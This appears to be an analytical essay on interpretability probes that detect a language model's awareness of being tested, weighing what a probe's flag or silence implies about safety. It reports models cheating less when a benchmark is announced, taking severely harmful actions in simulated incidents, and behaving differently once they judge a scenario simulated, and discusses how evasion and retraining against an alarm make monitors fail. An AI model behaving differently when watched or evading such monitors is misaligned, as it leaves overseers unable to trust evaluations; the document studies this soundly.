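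Testing whether behaviour depends on the model's belief that it is being tested helps whatever the reason for a probe's silence, because undetected awareness matters little if the model behaves the same either way. The expression $q(b_u - b_a)$ combines this evidence with the probe's. In peralice's experiment, cheating fell by 27 percentage points when an added line announced a benchmark. With that gap, the better illustrative probe would leave an error of about 1.8 points and the worse one about 9.7. If the gap were 2 points, even the worse probe would leave an error of about 0.7 points.

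Changing what the model believes is difficult. A statement in the prompt may not convince it, and steering may have too little effect or disturb other things. In one simulation modelled on Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30%. In a replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. Developers can't stage a test with real victims, which makes it hardest to convince a model that a situation is real when the potential harm is most serious.

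### Alarm or reassurance

thezvi argues that Anthropic should use its monitoring of reasoning text only as a last-resort alarm, because a developer that uses the results for anything else will end up optimising for obfuscation. The same argument could apply to probes.

The table above gives a statistical reason for the same policy. When the probe that catches only 20% of aware transcripts flags a transcript, the chance of awareness rises from 40% to 73%, but its silence lowers that chance only to 36%. Silence is informative only if misses are rare, and evasion makes them more common. Evasion can therefore make silence worthless as evidence, while an alarm still deserves attention if false positives are rare.

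Still, an instrument can't be informative in one direction only. For the better probe, the chances of awareness after a flag and after silence have to average out to the original 40%:

$$0.39 \times 92.3\% + 0.61 \times 6.6\% \approx 40\%.$$

If a flag should make a developer more worried, silence should make the developer at least slightly less worried. The alarm-only view makes more sense as a rule for developers, who have an interest in a reassuring result. But it does not remove the incentive to seek silence, because an alarm that delays a release gives a developer as much reason to want silence as a rule that counts silence in the model's favour. How the developer responds to an alarm matters more. If the developer retrains the model until the alarm stops, the probe has become a training target under either policy.

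How much reassurance a silent probe gives depends on how low a miss rate the developer has demonstrated for it on the current model and on the kind of test in question. No published probe for test awareness has been shown to have a low miss rate on unfamiliar, realistic tests. Until one has, a silent probe can add a little to a safety case that already rests on evidence from real use and on tests of whether the model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, but it can't establish that the model mistook the tests for real use.
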